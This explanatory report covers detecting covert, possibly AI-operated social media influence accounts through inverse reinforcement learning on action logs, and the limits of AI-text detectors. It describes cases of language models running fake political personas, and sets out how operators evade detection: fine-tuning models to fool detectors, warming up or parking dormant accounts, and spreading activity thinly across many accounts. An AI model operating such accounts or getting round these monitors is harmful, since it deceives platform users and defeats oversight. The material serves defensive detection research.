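# Inferring the objectives of AI-operated accounts from their actions with inverse reinforcement learning

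## What it means to infer an account's objective from its actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that take a record of what an actor did and estimate the objective that would explain it. Since 2020, researchers have used IRL to identify social media accounts that state-backed organisations secretly run, working from each account's activity without reading its posts. The approach looks more attractive now that large language models can write fluent text in whatever voice an operator asks for. So far, though, the evidence for it comes from accounts that people ran by hand.

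In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had banned a customer who sold political influence to clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes more than a hundred accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. The operator used Claude, the company's language model, to write the accounts' comments and to decide whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a stranger's post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. Nothing they posted went viral, but that apparently didn't matter to the operator, who wanted long, steady engagement around moderate-sounding political views.

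One such account might write comments that read exactly like a person's. The platform cannot see the instructions to Claude or the contract with the client, but it has a log of the account's activity. At 8:14 the account shared a news story; at 8:20 a stranger replied; at 8:21 the account answered; at 11:05 somebody reshared one of its older posts and the account did nothing. A month's log might run to several hundred lines, none of which include what the account wrote. Anthropic could see Claude's decisions to ignore posts, but the platform's log doesn't record them, so an analyst has to infer those decisions from gaps in the activity.

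### Who runs it, which model, and what for

How much someone can learn from a log of an account's actions depends on whether they want to know if software is running the account, which model the software uses, or what the account is for. Writing about detection often conflates these questions, even though answering one can easily leave the others unanswered.

Detecting whether an account is automated does not show whether it is manipulative. For example, a newspaper might run an openly labelled bot that posts each headline as the paper publishes it, while an employee of a propaganda agency poses as a voter in another country and argues about that country's election. The agency might then set up a language model to do the employee's job. A perfect detector of automation would flag the headline bot and the language model but not the employee, whereas someone worried about manipulation would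 want to flag the employee and the language model but not the headline bot. Knowing which model writes the posts is also of limited help, because the agency could switch models overnight and continue the same work, and the newspaper might use the same model as the agency to shorten its headlines.

The established terms make it easier to confuse whether software runs an account with what the account is for. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) defines bots as accounts controlled by software and trolls as human operators with ties to information-operation agencies. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) makes a similar distinction, with bots executing scripts and trolls being people who deliberately manipulate. "Bot" therefore describes only how an account is run, while "troll" describes both how it is run and its purpose.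 Combining the two in one word did little harm when covert persuasion needed a person. The accounts in the Anthropic case fit neither term, because they have the purpose of a troll but are run by software whose next move is not fixed by a script.

This report defines a *troll* by its purpose, as an account that an organisation runs covertly to manipulate discussion. The trolls in the main research datasets are people, but a troll can also be AI-operated. An *AI-operated account* is any account whose actions a large language model chooses, with or without a human steering it. Some AI-operated accounts are trolls. Others might openly disclose their use of AI and help someone with little time or a weak command of the language take part in a debate. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up and directs an account. *Organic* accounts belong to ordinary users and serve as the comparison.

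It is possible to know how an account is operated without knowing its objective. In September 2026, the Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had run roughly 1,000 fake accounts with agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. The company disputes what the accounts were for, but not that AI agents ran them or which model it used. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The investigation described this as manipulation of debate before an election, while a co-founder called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posts on both sides are consistent with either explanation, and also with an attempt to provoke conflict for its own sake.

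An objective can also change over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 invented news sites, and the accounts that promoted them, to a French advertising agency that changed political sides according to who was paying. Such a network serves several objectives at once. The agency wants fees, the client wants to shift public opinion, and a given account exists to get a particular link seen. A log of actions gives the most direct evidence about the last of these.

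Much of the technical work on AI agents leaves purpose aside, sometimes explicitly. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, set out to detect AI agents that operate web browsers "regardless of intent". Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, told six agent systems apart from one another, and from humans and older crawlers, without an error in their experiment. Three of the six ran on the same language model and were distinguished by their harness, the software that connects a model to a browser and carries out its actions, so telling agent systems apart does not necessarily identify the model behind them.

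### From behaviour to reward

IRL is aimed at the question of purpose, though in a restricted sense that its vocabulary makes plain.

A *state* is an account's situation at a given moment, such as whether somebody has just replied to it. An *action* is what the account does next, such as posting something new, resharing, replying or staying silent. A *trajectory* is the account's log rewritten as state-action pairs in time order. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, but doesn't explain why the account acts that way. For example, an account that receives a reply might answer 70% of the time and otherwise stay silent.

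The *reward function* is a mathematical stand-in for why an account acts as it does. It assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and the analyst models the actor as trying to accumulate as much reward as possible over time. A *Markov decision process* combines the states, the actions, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, the rewards, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a simplification for social media. An account that the same stranger has provoked for a week is in a different position from one that has just had a first friendly reply, but a model whose only relevant state is "somebody has replied" treats them alike. An analyst can include more history in the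 state, but then needs more data to estimate anything.

In Luceri and colleagues' application, each Twitter account is an actor and everyone else on Twitter is its environment. After the account tweets, other users reshare the tweet, reply to it or do nothing, and then the account acts again.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, for example by placing prizes and penalties in a maze, and a robot learns a route by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the robot's observed route to infer where the prizes must have been. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the standard statement of the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to obtain rewards that could train a machine to do a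 task well. One can copy behaviour without inferring any reward, by learning the policy alone, but Ng and Russell argued that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". The reward may also remain useful when the environment changes. If the walls of the maze move, the robot's old turns no longer predict much about its route, but the location of the prizes still does.

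Many reward functions would produce the same behaviour, so the problem has no unique answer. Suppose an account keeps posting new material whether or not anyone responds. An IRL method will tend to give posting a high reward, but a troll paid per post, an activist and a newspaper's headline bot could all be assigned that same high reward. IRL methods differ in how they choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The most common, *maximum-entropy IRL*, assumes that the actor favours rewarding behaviour but is otherwise as random as possible.

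A reward also differs from an objective in the everyday sense. The calculation assigns numbers to moves such as "post again after being ignored", but it doesn't identify a goal such as "discredit the opposition before the vote". To connect rewards to objectives, Luceri and colleagues use labelled examples. They estimate rewards for known trolls and for other users, then train a standard classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier flags an account, that account's rewards resemble those of known trolls. This can be useful, but it doesn't reveal the operator's plan.

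### Why actions might give an account away

One reason to infer an account's objective from its actions is that wording can be easy to change. The French agency's network rewrote the same news story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A detector tuned to the phrasing of one batch may therefore work poorly on the next, though how well text detectors hold up needs to be measured.

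A campaign has to post, reply or reshare to reach anyone, and the platform records these actions. If the actions that spread a message efficiently differ from what ordinary people do online, the difference should show up in the log whatever the words are. A troll could remove the difference by behaving like everyone else but, as Luceri and colleagues point out, this could get in the way of its goal. A troll can disguise its words with almost no effort but loses reach when it disguises its actions, and the whole argument depends on this difference.

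Schneider and colleagues state that action patterns are "significantly harder to obfuscate than content". Meta, which removes covert networks for deceptive behaviour rather than for what they post, takes a similar view. Every such network in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, and the company says it found them through signals that are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". This gives the claim about action patterns only limited support. Meta's signals also include technical indicators and links between accounts, so the detections cannot be attributed to sequences of actions alone. The report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it does not show how many Meta missed.

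The price difference may also not hold when language models replace people. An hour that a human troll spends chatting about football costs an hour's wages, but a language model can produce the same small talk for almost nothing. Operators have begun trying to make their accounts look ordinary. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic shut out in 2026, managed about a thousand fake accounts and put each through a "warm-up" period to make it seem real before using it. Other operators leave accounts dormant until they need them. Meta disabled more than 575,000 dormant accounts stockpiled for scams, and notes that such accounts produce none of the behavioural signals its usual classifiers need.

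A campaign must act, but if it has a thousand accounts, no single account has to act oddly. This is part of the worry about *malicious AI swarms*. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond, needs little human oversight, and can work across platforms. They warn that varied posting rhythms can get a swarm past older detectors that look for accounts acting in step. They still want platforms to monitor for coordination, and they expect a continuing arms race.

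Probably no one has yet deployed a swarm in this full sense. Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, sees no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale, and distinguishes them from centrally managed personas, a description that fits the 2025 Claude operation. The campaigns in the New York Times investigation come closer. US officials told the newspaper that agents had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating the message. IntelEye's co-founder said that its agents were not very successful at boosting engagement.

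### What would put this to the test

The claim that actions are harder to disguise than text is therefore a hypothesis, and it remains open for AI-operated accounts. A proper test would need AI-operated accounts with known objectives and organic accounts from the same conversations. It would compare a detector that uses only actions with one that uses only text. It would also need operators who are trying to hide, and a measure of how much reach they lose by hiding.

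Existing studies supply parts of this. Luceri and colleagues compared 342 Russian trolls with 1,981 other Twitter users, and the rewards they inferred ranked a random troll above a random user about 89% of the time. People ran the trolls, and nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the detector. Schneider and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, since they classified the same Reddit accounts by their actions and by their text, and also simulated attempts at evasion. Classifying by actions worked somewhat better overall, but three of their 99 trolls kept passing for ordinary users. These three mostly replied to others, while the rest started threads or commented directly on them, and their posts showed no clear marks of state-sponsored influence. They may have passed because they had given up the campaign, as the hypothesis would predict, or Reddit may have labelled them wrongly.

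The evidence on AI-operated accounts is different, because none of the following four studies fits a reward function to such accounts with known objectives. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the regularity of posting times on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to separate agents that post on their own schedule from those that a human has prompted. This is evidence about who controls an account, and only indirectly about their objective. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) detects social bots driven by language models and reports a peak accuracy of 98.46%, but it combines text with behaviour, and even its behavioural features draw on detectors of AI-generated content, so the figure doesn't show how accurate a method based on actions alone would be. Wang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues use behaviour alone, but at the finer level of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. A website can record these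 when an agent drives a browser, but an operator who posts through a programming interface never produces them.

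## How well detectors that read the text still work

Language models now usually write single short posts too fluently for a detector to recognise, particularly once an operator has adapted a model to the platform. Detectors work much more reliably on longer texts, or when a platform can combine many posts by the same account, which weakens the argument for working from the account's actions instead.

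### How a detector works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually a likely one, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The simplest detector runs a text through a language model, averages the words' log-probabilities, and flags the text if the average is high enough. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes this detector among its baselines.

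Some subjects are predictable whoever writes about them, so later methods correct for that. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, set out the formula for one of these, Fast-DetectGPT:

$$d = \frac{\sum_t (\ell_t - \mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \nu_t}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the word that appears at position $t$, $\mu_t$ is the average log-probability of the words a model would choose there, and $\nu_t$ is the variance around that average. People tend to pick less likely words than a model does, which lowers the score.

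Researchers can also train a classifier instead of using a formula. They fine-tune a small pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, on thousands of texts of known authorship until it separates human from machine writing. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram also work this way. A trained classifier can rely on any difference between the human and machine examples, including differences unrelated to who wrote them.

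With either method, a single word is very weak evidence. If each word contributed independently, the gap between human and machine scores would grow in proportion to the number of words, while the random variation would grow only with the square root of that number. The scores would then be about four and a half times as clearly separated for a 300-word essay as for a 15-word post. Some posts contain no evidence at all. Zhou and Zhan had a model write posts from the facts in real disaster tweets, and one result was "82 killed in Philippines by 7.2-magnitude earthquake." 7% of the model's posts were identical to the lightly proofread versions of the human ones.

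### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023) ran an early test on real accounts in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. ChatGPT refused some requests with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and careless operators let their software post the refusals. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts weren't bots. Of 100 accounts they checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people posting or resharing ChatGPT's output.

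Several of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, including fox8.news, so Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and they used stolen selfies to look like real people.

Botometer, then a standard tool for finding bots on Twitter, missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts. It used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and network, so misreading the text was not its only failure. The accounts' behaviour did differ from that of human accounts, which varied widely in how they divided their activity between original posts, replies and reshares. The fox8 accounts clustered around a similar mix, which somebody looking at one account at a time would probably not notice. Yang and Menczer suspected that a single probabilistic program was choosing what all of them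 did next.

Text detectors did little better. GPTZero gave even the refusals a near-zero probability of being machine-written. OpenAI's classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the other tweets were spread across the whole range. Averaging its scores over each account's tweets separated the botnet from 1,140 human accounts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that are flagged, and 1 is perfect).

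Yang and Menczer then tried the same threshold on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms were accounts with only one or two very short tweets to average. The threshold was 52.7, and "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier.

The botnet represents only operators who made an obvious mistake, and Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out the telltale phrases. But *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identifies leaked prompt instructions in the output of a more recent AI-driven influence campaign.

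### Short posts in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved greatly since then, at least against models that nobody has customised. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, took 11,000 human tweets on 11 contentious subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, and had several models write new tweets with the same topics and stances. GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of an even mix of human and GPT-4o tweets.

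The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets, as a moderately competent operator might. Across the models they tried, fine-tuning cost between three cents and $26 and took at most three hours. GPTZero's accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o fell to 49.4%, about chance, and none of the other three off-the-shelf detectors reached 52%. Human readers' accuracy was 61% on the original model and 54% on the fine-tuned one.

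A RoBERTa classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on the adapted model's own output did better, at 71.6%, though the same kind of classifier had reached 99.9% before the model was fine-tuned. A platform would rarely have such training data, because an operator has no reason to share a private model. Output from even a very similar model was a poor substitute. For one small Llama model, accuracy fell from 86% to 78% when the classifier was trained on output from a version that differed only in how many tweets it had learned from.

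Zhou and Zhan got still worse results on 12,000 posts about nine disasters. People wrote half of the posts, some of which software had lightly proofread, and Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on disaster posts, wrote the other half. The original human posts averaged 15 words. Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model had AUCs between 0.402 and 0.517. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written post above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms near 5%, the best combination caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the machine-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

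Retraining OSM-Det's final layer on other disasters raised its AUC to 0.817, but that score appears to depend partly on artifacts in the data. Zhou and Zhan's data cleaning had left a stray retweet marker in about 11% of the machine-written posts and in none of the human ones. A crude classifier using only seven surface features, such as this marker and the post's length, beat the retrained detector at telling original human posts from plain factual machine ones (0.784 against 0.733). After the researchers removed the markers and similar cues, the detector's score on that comparison dropped to 0.594. High benchmark scores for text detectors deserve some suspicion until someone has checked the data for such cues.

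Neither experiment tested Pangram, which has the strongest record among commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found it the only tool that could keep false positives to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. The Decoder reports that Pangram was also the most reliable detector on the study's passages of 50 words or fewer. General-purpose models have also become good at telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero for them, although the rates rise on newer text. However, its documents are much longer than posts. They average about 750 words, based on the $376 it costs to run Pangram on 1,000 of them at five cents per 100 words.

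Pangram works best on complete sentences and texts of more than 100 words, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), and few social media replies meet either condition. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but classified between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones as fully human, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied strongly with the version of the model used for rewriting. A flag from such a detector is therefore fairly good evidence of machine writing, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

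The amount of text can reverse a detector's result. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer describes Pangram labelling a 300-word passage of his as entirely AI-written, then the 5,000-word essay that contained it as entirely human. This is one anecdote, from a writer who says he used no AI.

### Adding up many posts

A platform can usually judge an account by more than one post. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human-written ones, so it is wrong about 40% of individual posts. Over 100 posts, an account that posts only machine-written text would collect about 60 flags, and one that posts only human-written text would collect about 40. Either account would end up on the wrong side of 50 flags by chance only 2% to 3% of the time.

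Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested text detectors on the fox8 accounts. They first trained classifiers on harder examples, for which a language model read a real Reddit or Telegram user's past messages and wrote a reply in that user's style at a point where the user had really replied. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.969 on held-out posts of this kind, and 0.92 on those shorter than 50 characters. On single fox8 tweets, which came from a different platform and a different model, no classifier exceeded 0.722. Averaging the scores of all an account's tweets raised the best result to 0.989 and OSM-Det's from 0.620 to 0.861.

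Twenty tweets per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. If errors on different tweets were independent and the scores followed a bell curve, the AUC should have been above 0.99. The shortfall is unsurprising, since a person who writes stiffly tends to do so in every post, and averaging across tweets doesn't remove that kind of error.

The 0.989 may overstate how well detection works in practice. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the fox8 accounts used an early ChatGPT and revealed themselves as bots, so present-day bots may be harder to find. The human accounts in the dataset tweeted years before ChatGPT existed, and mostly not about cryptocurrency, so a classifier might partly be detecting the period or the subject. Yang and Menczer's averaged scores also looked good on these accounts, but then flagged 41% of a random sample.

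The method of combining scores matters too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports higher false-positive rates for applicants who had each submitted several essays than for single essays. Rates rise this way if one flagged text is enough to flag its author. With a 1% false-positive rate per post, that rule would wrongly flag about 87% of ordinary users who had posted 200 times.

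An operator with a thousand accounts can defeat detection that averages scores by account if each account posts rarely. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) embedded GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, compared several detectors (RoBERTa did best), and combined the message scores by user, time window and topic. The combined scores revealed the small campaigns he had simulated. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of posts on any subject, then flags 40% of the posts on a new hashtag within an hour. Chance probably wouldn't explain the jump, even if the detector is unreliable on any single post.

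This is good evidence that weak text detectors can still be useful, and it counts against the unqualified claim that content-based detection has failed. But averaging scores only helps if the detector is at least slightly better than guessing. For an adapted model like the one Dawkins and colleagues built, off-the-shelf scores contained almost no information, so averaging a thousand of them wouldn't help. Most of the detectors in Zhou and Zhan's test scored below 0.5, so averaging would have made the machine-written accounts look more reliably human.

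Grimme also applied the method to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. Real posts like these have no ground-truth labels to check the results against. A burst of machine-written posts on a new topic could be a campaign or many people reacting to the same news with the same writing tool.

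### What a perfect text detector would leave open

People who use AI to write their own posts are hard to count. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), which introduced OSM-Det, estimates that the machine-written share of Reddit posts rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. The first figure predates ChatGPT and may be mostly false alarms. Among social media professionals, 95% already work with AI, according to iBusiness' *Social Media* (2026).

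Dawkins and colleagues note that AI can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others. Someone who drafts a post in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English is still the author for a platform's purposes, yet a detector could correctly report that a machine produced every word. A persona in an influence campaign would get the same label. Treating partly machine-written text as suspicious flags even more people. In the admissions data, counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's false positives about tenfold.

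Detecting whether a machine wrote a post is also a separate task from identifying what the post argues, which the text classifier in Schneider and colleagues' Reddit comparison could do. Much of what an account does involves no writing of its own. Reshares and quotes made up 38% of the fox8 accounts' activity, and a plain reshare contains only someone else's words.

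## Turning a platform log into states and actions

Before IRL can use the entries in a platform's log, such as the record of a reshare, an analyst has to rewrite them as states and actions. This work is mostly routine, but it determines which differences between accounts IRL can detect.

### From events to a trajectory

The analyst first collects everything the account did and everything other users did to it. In the Twitter scheme of Luceri and colleagues, the account can post an original tweet, retweet another user's post, or reply to or mention another user. Other users can retweet the account, reply to it or mention it. The analyst then merges both sets of events and sorts them by time.

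Other users' behaviour then becomes the state, and the account's own behaviour becomes the action. There are three states, written in capitals: somebody has retweeted the account (RT), somebody has replied to or mentioned it (RP), or nobody has engaged with it (NT, for "nothing"). There are four actions, written in small letters: tweet (tw), retweet (rt), reply or mention (rp), and do nothing (nt).

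Logs don't record inaction, so the action "nothing" needs a rule. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, reuse the scheme with a different classifier and state the rule. An account that doesn't react to feedback counts as silent, so if two other accounts reply to it in a row, it counts as having done nothing after the first reply. An account that keeps acting without feedback stays in the no-feedback state (NT), so if it tweets twice in a row, its second tweet falls in that state.

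An invented log of ten events shows how this works:

| Time | Event | Code | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 8:14 | The account posts a link to a news story | tw | (NT, tw) |
| Mon 8:20 | A stranger replies | RP | joins the next event |
| Mon 8:21 | The account answers | rp | (RP, rp) |
| Mon 8:40 | The account posts another link | tw | (NT, tw) |
| Mon 8:41 | The account retweets a newspaper | rt | (NT, rt) |
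| Mon 11:05 | Somebody retweets one of the account's older posts | RT | (RT, nt) |
| Mon 11:30 | Somebody else retweets it too | RT | joins the next event |
| Mon 11:32 | The account posts a third link | tw | (RT, tw) |
| Mon 15:10 | A user mentions the account | RP | joins the next event |
| Tue 9:00 | The account posts a fourth link | tw | (RP, tw) |

The ten events make a trajectory of seven pairs.

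Luceri and colleagues encode each state-action pair as five binary features, one each for RT, RP, tw, rt and rp. The pair (RP, rp) becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and (NT, tw) becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Three states and four actions give twelve possible pairs, but in the form of IRL the researchers chose, a pair's reward is a weighted sum of its features, so five weights determine all twelve rewards. The extra reward for tweeting rather than retweeting must therefore be the same after a reply as after no response, even if the account behaves quite differently in the two situations.

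IRL also needs to know how other users tend to respond, and the transition probabilities supply this. Luceri and colleagues estimate them by counting triples of state, action and next state:

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{\sum_{s''} N(s, a, s'')}$$

Here $N(s, a, s')$ is the number of times the account was in state $s$, took action $a$ and then moved to state $s'$. In the invented log, the account tweeted twice in state NT. A reply followed one tweet and nothing followed the other, so the estimate is 1/2 for RP, 1/2 for NT and zero for RT. The account retweeted only once in state NT, and somebody then retweeted the account, so the estimate for RT after that action is 1.

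This last number is misleading because the person who retweeted the account at 11:05 picked an older post and may never have seen what the account did at 8:41. The trajectory doesn't record which post a response belongs to, so every response counts as a consequence of the account's latest action.

The estimates also rest on very little data. Seven pairs contain only six transitions, which here cover just five of the twelve possible pairs. Real histories are longer, but not always by much. Luceri and colleagues model each account from its own history alone, and they accept accounts with as few as ten posts of their own and ten by other people that involve them. Twenty events are very few to estimate a table of 36 probabilities.

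Even that low threshold excluded most of the trolls. In the Twitter data, 342 of 1,148 met it. On Reddit, Schneider and colleagues began with the 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Only 147 had any activity left to retrieve, and 99 of those had at least ten interactions. Spreading a campaign over many rarely used accounts already defeats averaging text scores by account, and it would also keep most of those accounts out of this kind of analysis.

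Counting the actions taken in each state, instead of the next states, gives the empirical policy, which involves no reward. The invented account acted three times in state NT, tweeting twice and retweeting once, so its empirical policy there is 2/3 tweet and 1/3 retweet.

### Two other encodings

Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied accounts that spread pro-Russian messages on Twitter after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. To see whether these accounts reacted differently to supporters and critics, they kept the four actions but split the reply state into supportive and opposing replies. This gives sixteen state-action pairs and six binary features.

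To split the replies into supportive and opposing, Geissler and Feuerriegel trained a language model on 1,250 replies labelled by crowd workers, then used it to label the rest. They counted neutral replies as opposing, so a puzzled question goes into the same state as an accusation of war crimes. The model also labelled a smaller share of replies as supportive than the crowd workers did (26% against 41%), so it may have missed some supportive replies.

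Reddit needs a different scheme because its conversations are trees. A user can start a thread, comment directly on the opening post (a "root comment"), or reply to another comment. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025) built an encoding around these moves in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to compare ordinary users with one another. Schneider and colleagues later adopted it for trolls.

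The six actions are starting a thread, posting a root comment, waiting for a reply, and posting a reply that agrees, disagrees or is neutral. Three of the twelve states describe receiving a reply of each kind. The other nine describe what the account last did. One of these is for having started a thread, and the other eight cover root comments and the three kinds of reply, with separate states for a first interaction and for an account that is already engaged. An account that starts a thread, waits, receives a reply that disagrees, and disagrees in return produces two state-action pairs: (started a thread, wait) and (received disagreement, post disagreement).

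| | Luceri and colleagues | Geissler and Feuerriegel | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | Twitter | Reddit |
| States | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Actions | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Possible pairs | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| What the state describes | how others last responded | how others last responded, and whether they were supportive | mostly the account's own last move |
| Needs the text of posts | no | yes, for states | yes, for states and actions |

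The Reddit scheme includes the account's own last move in the state, so it can capture habits such as following one new thread with another. The Twitter schemes record a tweet that follows a tweet and a tweet that follows a retweet the same way, as (NT, tw). Including the last move also means there is a larger table to fill. Yuan and colleagues warn that IRL needs a lot of data when there are many states and actions, and that it may not reach a meaningful result on platforms with sparse data.

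### The text inside the Reddit scheme

Yuan and colleagues use DeBERTaV3, a small pretrained language model, to decide whether a reply agrees with the comment it answers. They fine-tuned it on pairs of comments and replies from five political subreddits (Reddit's topic communities), including ones about Brexit and climate. It correctly labeled 68.3% of the pairs it hadn't seen in training. If its errors were independent, it would label both a reply and the answer to that reply correctly less than half the time. The test pairs came from the same five subreddits, but the users in the study also discussed football and Minecraft, and the model may well be less accurate on those topics.

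Only three of the twelve states and three of the six actions don't use these labels, so 63 of the 72 possible state-action pairs depend on how the model labeled at least one reply.

The Reddit results therefore depend partly on text, although Schneider and colleagues present their method as an alternative to reading content. An operator could exploit this by having a language model phrase every objection politely. The classifier might then label the account neutral instead of disagreeing, even if the account replied to the same people at the same times. This is probably a small problem for the trolls in the study, because most of them rarely replied and so few of their own actions carried a label. Schneider and colleagues also tried a simpler encoding with three types of action and no agreement labels, which did about as well when given ten actions per account. The labels would matter more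 for accounts that mostly converse, as the personas in the 2025 Claude operation did.

### Time, silence and votes

All three encodings keep the order of events but discard the time between them. In the invented log, the account tweeted two minutes after a retweet on Monday and nearly eighteen hours after a mention on Tuesday. Both tweets therefore count as reactions to the preceding event, though the second looks more like the start of a new working day.

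Schneider and colleagues found that trolls on Reddit posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, against 12.8% for organic users, and went silent for more than 72 hours 4.4% of the time, against 1.3%. The states in their model don't record these gaps, so timing can enter only indirectly, through how often an account waits for a reply. They also tried a simpler encoding that inserts a marker between two actions to show whether minutes, hours, days or weeks passed. They suggest a semi-Markov model as well, which would include the length of each wait directly.

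Silence is harder to recover than time, because the Twitter data record an account's silence only when someone else's tweet involves that account. A day on which the account posts nothing and nobody mentions it leaves no trace, so the pair (NT, nt) never occurs. Ezzeddine and colleagues drop this pair and work with the other eleven. Luceri and colleagues keep it and report that its estimated reward hardly varies between accounts, which they attribute to the missing observations. Their encoding would prevent it from varying anyway, because all five features are zero for this pair and the reward, a weighted sum of those features, is therefore zero for every account.

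Popular accounts can look passive even when they post all day, because the number of times an account is recorded as "doing nothing" depends partly on the size of its audience. If 200 people retweet a post before its author does anything else, the author's trajectory gains 199 copies of (RT, nt), compared with one copy if two people retweet it. This could matter for detection, because the reward for staying silent after a reply or mention was the most useful of the twelve to the classifier that Luceri and colleagues trained.

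Some actions have no code. Yuan and colleagues leave out upvotes and downvotes because public data don't reliably show when a user cast them, and neither Twitter scheme includes likes. An account used only to boost other people's posts with votes or likes would therefore look idle. The likes that Claude chose for the personas in the 2025 operation would produce no state-action pairs. Private messages and activity in closed groups are also missing, as Schneider and colleagues note. Views are missing too, so an analyst can't distinguish an account that read a reply and ignored it from one that never saw it.

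### What the platform has and what researchers can get

The platform holds much of the missing data. X's published recommendation code includes a real-time stream of user actions and a service that collects both explicit signals, such as likes and replies, and implicit ones, such as profile visits and clicks on tweets. According to PPC Land, the code X released in January 2026 uses a person's engagement history to predict fifteen kinds of engagement, including how long they linger on a post and whether they mute, block or report its author.

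With records like these, a platform could add a state for "has opened the reply" and observe the decision to ignore it, at least for accounts that use the app or website. It could also fill in the missing pair (NT, nt) by recording each visit when an account read its feed and posted nothing. None of the three encodings uses such data.

Outside researchers have much less data, and their access has been shrinking. Twitter had suspended the trolls' accounts, so Luceri and colleagues had to rely on tweets that other researchers had obtained through Crimson Hexagon, a paid service. Yuan and colleagues had 1.3 terabytes of compressed text covering all of Reddit from 2015 to the start of 2022. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how platforms have since restricted access: X charges high fees for its data, Meta has closed its CrowdTangle tool, and TikTok's research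 interface is incomplete and unreliable.

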